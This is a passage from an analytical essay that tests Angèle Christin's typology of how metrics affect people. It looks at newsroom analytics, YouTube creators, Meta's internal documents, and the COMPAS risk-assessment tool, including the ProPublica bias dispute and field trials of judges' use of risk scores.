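The answer depends on how a newsroom uses the data, however. A publisher would be triaging if it used the same readership figures in a rule that drops any story from the homepage once its audience falls below a threshold. Christin's fieldwork ended in 2015, so it can't show how many newsrooms have since handed placement to software. Searches turned up no study from 2025 or 2026 of news sites that have done so, which leaves her answer untested for the present.

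Social media feeds, which Christin lists among her examples of triaging, sort news stories automatically, whatever the newsroom does. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts from friends and family over those from businesses and news organisations. Even if an editor put a story at the top of the homepage, Facebook could therefore show it lower in the feed, and many people who would have found it there could miss it.

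Christin also looks for triaging among articles, although she says the subjects are journalists. Gawker paid staff bonuses when a site reached its visitor target, so traffic could have predefined consequences for the people being measured, as in triaging. But the bonuses were mainly an incentive, so nudging describes them better.

### YouTube creators and the managers of Meta

Journalists at The Notebook could ignore their traffic because they could also be judged by their colleagues and by professional standards. In *The Drama of Metrics*, Christin and Lewis (2021) studied people with much less of this protection, the creators of YouTube "drama" channels, who comment on the quarrels and scandals of the platform's biggest celebrities. Christin and Lewis asked how it feels to have one's worth online depend almost exclusively on metrics.

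For these creators, the numbers stood for both income and social status, and traffic figures could become a spectacle. Christin and Lewis still found that creators had several ways of distancing themselves from metrics. This suggests that resistance doesn't require a newsroom or a long professional tradition, though these probably make it easier. O'Meara interviewed 16 social media influencers for *The many meanings of measure* (2026) and found that they alternated between believing in the numbers and treating them as something imposed on them that didn't define their worth.

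In 2024 Christin and six co-authors studied the people who run such systems, a group that the typology had left for further research. They analysed public material that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had produced since 2010, and internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked in 2021. They found that the company justifies its decisions on three grounds: engagement (which brings in advertising revenue), the quality of public debate, and the wellbeing of users. Different teams are responsible for measuring each, using daily active users for engagement, for example, voter turnout for public debate and satisfaction surveys for wellbeing. When the three conflict, the company usually puts engagement first.

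Public statements are better evidence of how a company defends its decisions than of how it makes them, so the argument relies heavily on the leaked documents. One concerns Project Daisy, a test in which Instagram hid the public count of likes. Hiding the count didn't improve teenagers' experience of the app, but Instagram introduced the option to hide it anyway. Executives had written that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram "cares about its users".

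Christin's distinction between nudging and homogenizing depends on intentions, but it is hard to say what the company as a whole intended. The like count helped keep people on the app, but some staff wanted to hide it for users' wellbeing, and executives saw hiding it as good publicity.

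## COMPAS risk scores in criminal courts

Christin's other digital case is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It is a commercial risk-assessment tool that uses statistics to score a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court. American courts and corrections agencies have used it in decisions from bail to parole. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called Equivant.

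Christin calls COMPAS one of the most widely used programs of its kind. Searches turned up no current count of its users, but it has spread well beyond one state. Michigan has a *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) for officials who write pre-sentence reports, and New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, studied its use by 56 county probation departments.

### From 137 items to one number

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. An official evidently uses records to answer some of them, such as how often "this person" has gone to jail for 30 days or more. Others, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, depend on the defendant's answers.

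Most of these items don't count toward the recidivism scores. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes how the scores are calculated, based on the company's documentation. The software first combines related items into subscales. The general recidivism score uses three: criminal involvement (4 items), substance abuse (10) and problems with work and education (12). The violent recidivism score also uses the work and education subscale, along with history of violence (9) and history of noncompliance (5). Each score uses 26 items, plus the defendant's current age and age at first offence. A formula multiplies each part by a weight and adds up the results, but the company doesn't publish the weights.

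The company's own count is even lower. After a 2018 paper described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment "has six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs. Equivant is presumably counting subscales and ages rather than questions, which would put its count close to the five that Rudin and colleagues list for each score.

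The software then converts the raw result into a score from 1 to 10 by ranking it against results from a local population. Among the 16,303 New York probation cases that DCJS studied, each score covered about a tenth of the cases, and rearrests rose with each step. A 9 therefore means that the raw result was higher than roughly 80% of the comparison group's, not that the person has a 90% chance of reoffending. Because the comparison group is local, the same answers could produce a different score in a different place.

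The scores are informative but often wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so random scores would have an AUC of about 0.5.

### The sentencing table as a forerunner

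Christin's example of paper-based triaging in the courts is the federal sentencing guidelines, which came out of the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The guidelines convert a defendant's record into criminal history points, from 0 to 13 or more, and place the offence in one of 43 levels. A table gives a range of prison terms for each combination, and judges had to choose a sentence within that range. Congress wanted sentences to be more consistent and objective, though Christin notes that the results didn't always match these aims.

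The federal sentencing guidelines fit Christin's definition of triaging better than COMPAS does. They had a measurement, a set of categories and a treatment the judge had to give until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. COMPAS has the measurement and the categories, but a score of 8 doesn't require any particular sentence. This is hard to reconcile with Christin's suggestion that digital data intensifies older processes, because the paper system constrained judges more. It was also open to inspection, since defendants could check the arithmetic in the sentencing table, which they can't do with a COMPAS score.

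### Christin's five answers

Christin finds tracking, triaging and valuating in COMPAS, but not homogenizing or nudging. Triaging is the most important of the three, and it depends on how judges use the scores.

Christin counts COMPAS as **tracking** because it records defendants' activities and attitudes, and because defendants are likely to answer in ways they believe will lower their scores. The second claim is plausible, but she cites no evidence for it, and searches found no study of whether defendants do this. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, seems to have expected some dishonesty, since its 2011 field guide covers a "lie scale" and a test for random answers. Defendants also have many opportunities to answer dishonestly. Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct the four criminal involvement items from public data, but none of the other 22 behind the general score, and many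 of those probably depend on what the defendant tells the interviewer.

Even so, a defendant who hides a drug habit has changed an answer without changing the habit. Tracking works through internalization, so tailoring answers is closer to gaming. COMPAS would be tracking in Christin's sense if people lived differently because they expected to be scored one day, which seems unlikely for most.

Christin rejects **homogenizing** because the overwhelming majority of defendants don't know their own scores and so can't compare themselves with one another. Christin is probably right, but there are exceptions. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Wisconsin defendant named Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS after his pre-sentence report rated him a high risk on three of its scales, and the state's supreme court upheld the tool's use in July 2016.

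Christin's "no" on homogenizing is right about defendants' behaviour but wrong about how they appear to the court. In the law school case, she counted applicants' comparisons of schools as part of homogenizing. Judges and prosecutors can compare defendants in the same way, and the final step of the scoring ranks each defendant against others. A burglar with a drug problem and an unemployed man who got into a fight may both score 6. Putting such different people on one scale is commensuration, which was enough for Christin to say yes for the Kinsey reports. COMPAS lacks the further step in which those being measured copy whatever scores well, because defendants can't see what that is.

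She rejects **nudging** because COMPAS "does not seek to change their behavior" and instead affects the decisions of judges and prosecutors. This description of the tool's purpose is doubtful. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, its makers designed it to help probation officers choose types of treatment, not to guide sentencing. equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* describes such tools as being as much about an offender's needs as about risk. Michigan's manual likewise links assessment to programmes that reduce reoffending and advises structuring 40–70% of an offender's time for the first three to nine months in the community, both of which are meant to change behaviour.

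Christin can still defend her answer on different grounds, because nudging relies on reactivity, which means that people respond to being measured. If a COMPAS report leads a probation officer to send a man to a treatment programme and he stops drinking as a result, he is responding to the programme rather than the measurement, and he may never have seen the score.

As for **valuating**, Christin argues that COMPAS gives weight to "risk", an elusive notion in criminal justice, and so puts deterrence and incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up) at the centre of the process. As with the corruption indexes, something other than the data subject gains standing, since a high score makes risk more prominent and the defendant less trusted. The tools may also give standing to the officials who use them. Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large criminal courts for *Assessing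 the Risks of Risk Assessments* and argues that a risk assessment may lend legitimacy to judges who face competing pressures, but that its measurement errors can erode it.

### ProPublica and the dispute over bias

Christin writes that COMPAS "has been found to be biased against African American defendants", citing an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica (2016). Its reporters obtained scores for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The general score was right 61% of the time, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), compared with the 68% that Northpointe claimed.

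The errors differed by race. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, objecting that these error rates do not account for the different rates at which the two groups reoffend. By its own measures, the scales were equally accurate for both. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in the journal *Federal Probation*, also disputed the finding.

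Both sides could be right about the numbers because they were measuring different things. Northpointe measured predictive parity, which means that a given label means the same for both groups, while ProPublica measured whether the errors fell equally on both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a tool generally can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

For example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 400 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose also that the labels are equally reliable, so that in both groups 70% of people labeled "high risk" reoffend and 30% of those labeled "low risk" do.

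| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" label | 500 people, of whom 350 reoffend | 250 people, of whom 175 reoffend |
| "Low risk" label | 500 people, of whom 150 reoffend | 750 people, of whom 225 reoffend |
| Wrongly rated high, among those who don't reoffend | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |
| Wrongly rated low, among those who do reoffend | 150 of 500 (30%) | 225 of 400 (56%) |

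People with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but a member of group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely as one in group B to be labeled high risk. A court could equalize these errors by setting a lower threshold for group B, but then "high risk" would mean a lower risk in group B than in group A. The labels can have both the same meaning and the same error rates in the two groups only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

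So a court can't choose between the standards on mathematical grounds alone. A judge who has to interpret a score has good reason to want it to mean the same for everyone, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has better reason to care about the error rates. The reoffending rates are also less reliable than Northpointe suggested in its reply. Studies usually count new arrests or convictions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that these depend partly on local police resources. If the police watch one group more closely, that group will seem to reoffend more.

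ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar records, ages and later offences. This claim is weaker, because Rudin and colleagues found that ProPublica had made a wrong assumption about how the score depends on age, and that COMPAS doesn't necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. That undermines the statistical comparison but doesn't change the raw error rates. Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age would be just as unfair by ProPublica's standard.

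This supports Christin's general worry that triaging reproduces inequality, but it doesn't fully support her explanation. She attributes the problem mainly to algorithms that learn from records of past discrimination. Rudin and colleagues point out that COMPAS isn't a machine-learning system, and in the example above, unequal rates of reoffending, whatever their cause, are enough to produce unequal errors without any discrimination in the data.

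### Do the scores decide what happens to people?

Christin's conclusion that COMPAS triages defendants also requires that their treatment follow from their risk category. She writes that high-risk defendants are more likely to go to prison and that low-risk ones usually get probation, but adds the large qualification that "this depends on the court". Judges weigh COMPAS scores against other considerations, just as editors do with Chartbeat's data, and that was her reason for concluding that Chartbeat does not triage.

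Christin's own fieldwork makes the problem worse. Her *Big Data & Society* article *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) compares five newsrooms (three in Paris, two in New York) with four criminal courts (three in the United States, one in France). In the courts, she interviewed judges, defence attorneys, probation officers and others. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, she found a gap in both fields between the tools' intended and actual uses, which sociologists call decoupling. Managers described their organisations as modern and data-driven, while many judges and prosecutors didn't use the risk scores at all. Many people in the courts doubted the reliability of tools made by for-profit companies. One former prosecutor preferred "to look at actual behaviors" and called the data behind the scores controversial.

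In the typology, Christin uses this study as her source for the foot-dragging, gaming and open critique that make nudges fail. But the judges and prosecutors who ignored the scores were users of the data, not its subjects. The journalists were both users and subjects, which makes the two fields look more alike than they are. A defendant can't drag his feet over a score he has never seen, though a sceptical judge may ignore it.

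Most of the quantitative research has similar findings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The first randomized field trial, in Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simpler tool that uses nine factors, on 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who didn't see it. The 70% figure doesn't show that the tool influenced them, because they might have made the same decisions without it.

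A larger trial in Utah measured both how often judges agreed with the PSA and whether seeing it changed their decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four counties, where chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Utah judges make this first decision from paper files, without a hearing, so they had little other information to weigh against the score. The PSA recommended release but the judge imposed cash bail in 52.7% of all cases when the judge did not see the score, and in 46.1% when the judge did. That works out at about 80% and 72% of the cases in which the PSA recommended release. Seeing the score swayed some judges, but they still overruled most of its recommendations to release.

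Research on sentencing has similar findings. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores for felonies and found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). This also counts against a strong version of Christin's claim about valuating, since risk evidently didn't replace older ideas about youth and blame. Pennsylvania judges have overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) argues that their distrust of the tool can't fully explain this.

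None of these studies tested COMPAS, and judges might treat its long, secret questionnaire differently from the PSA, whose nine factors are public. Still, the evidence suggests that a risk score usually works as advice. Christin's judgment that COMPAS triages people fits how its makers designed its categories, but whether it fits how defendants are treated depends on the court, as she says.

### Courts and police departments

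Brayne and Christin (2020) argue in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* that risk scores can bring change even if judges ignore them. They compared a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. In both, supporters justified predictive software as more objective and efficient than human judgement, while police officers and legal professionals feared that it would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. Both groups resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data.

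Brayne and Christin conclude that the software moves discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation rather than removing it. This could happen when an official codes an ambiguous answer on a questionnaire, because the official's judgement may alter the score but the judge sees only a number. By contrast, a judge who departs from the sentencing guidelines does so in open court, where a lawyer can object.

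Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the software than people in the court, who could ignore it without penalty. Brayne and Christin attribute this difference to the police department's stricter hierarchy and closer supervision.

In *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, Christin (2020) returns to this comparison and uses her typology to explain it. The article is about how ethnographers can study algorithms whose workings are secret, and it proposes, among other things, comparing tools across settings. She describes risk-assessment tools in courts as primarily triaging technologies, which sort defendants to match them with existing options for prison or rehabilitation. She calls predictive policing tools "dragnet" technologies, which gather and store data about possible crimes and criminals over time. Legal professionals often found their tools mysterious, while police officers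 didn't think theirs were especially opaque.

This applies the typology more usefully than a column of yeses and noes, because it identifies a tool's main function. It also casts doubt on the yes that COMPAS gets for tracking. Christin writes here that the primary role of court tools is "not so much to collect data indiscriminately about defendants", which is hard to reconcile with giving COMPAS the same yes as software that follows people for years. "Dragnet" isn't one of her five mechanisms either. It resembles tracking, but it describes how the police collect data rather than how people respond, and people can be caught in a dragnet without knowing about it.

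Christin notes that predictive policing systems track police officers as well as suspects, so officers are both users and subjects of the data. They know they are tracked and resent it, so they may fit her account of tracking better than most of the people in the database.
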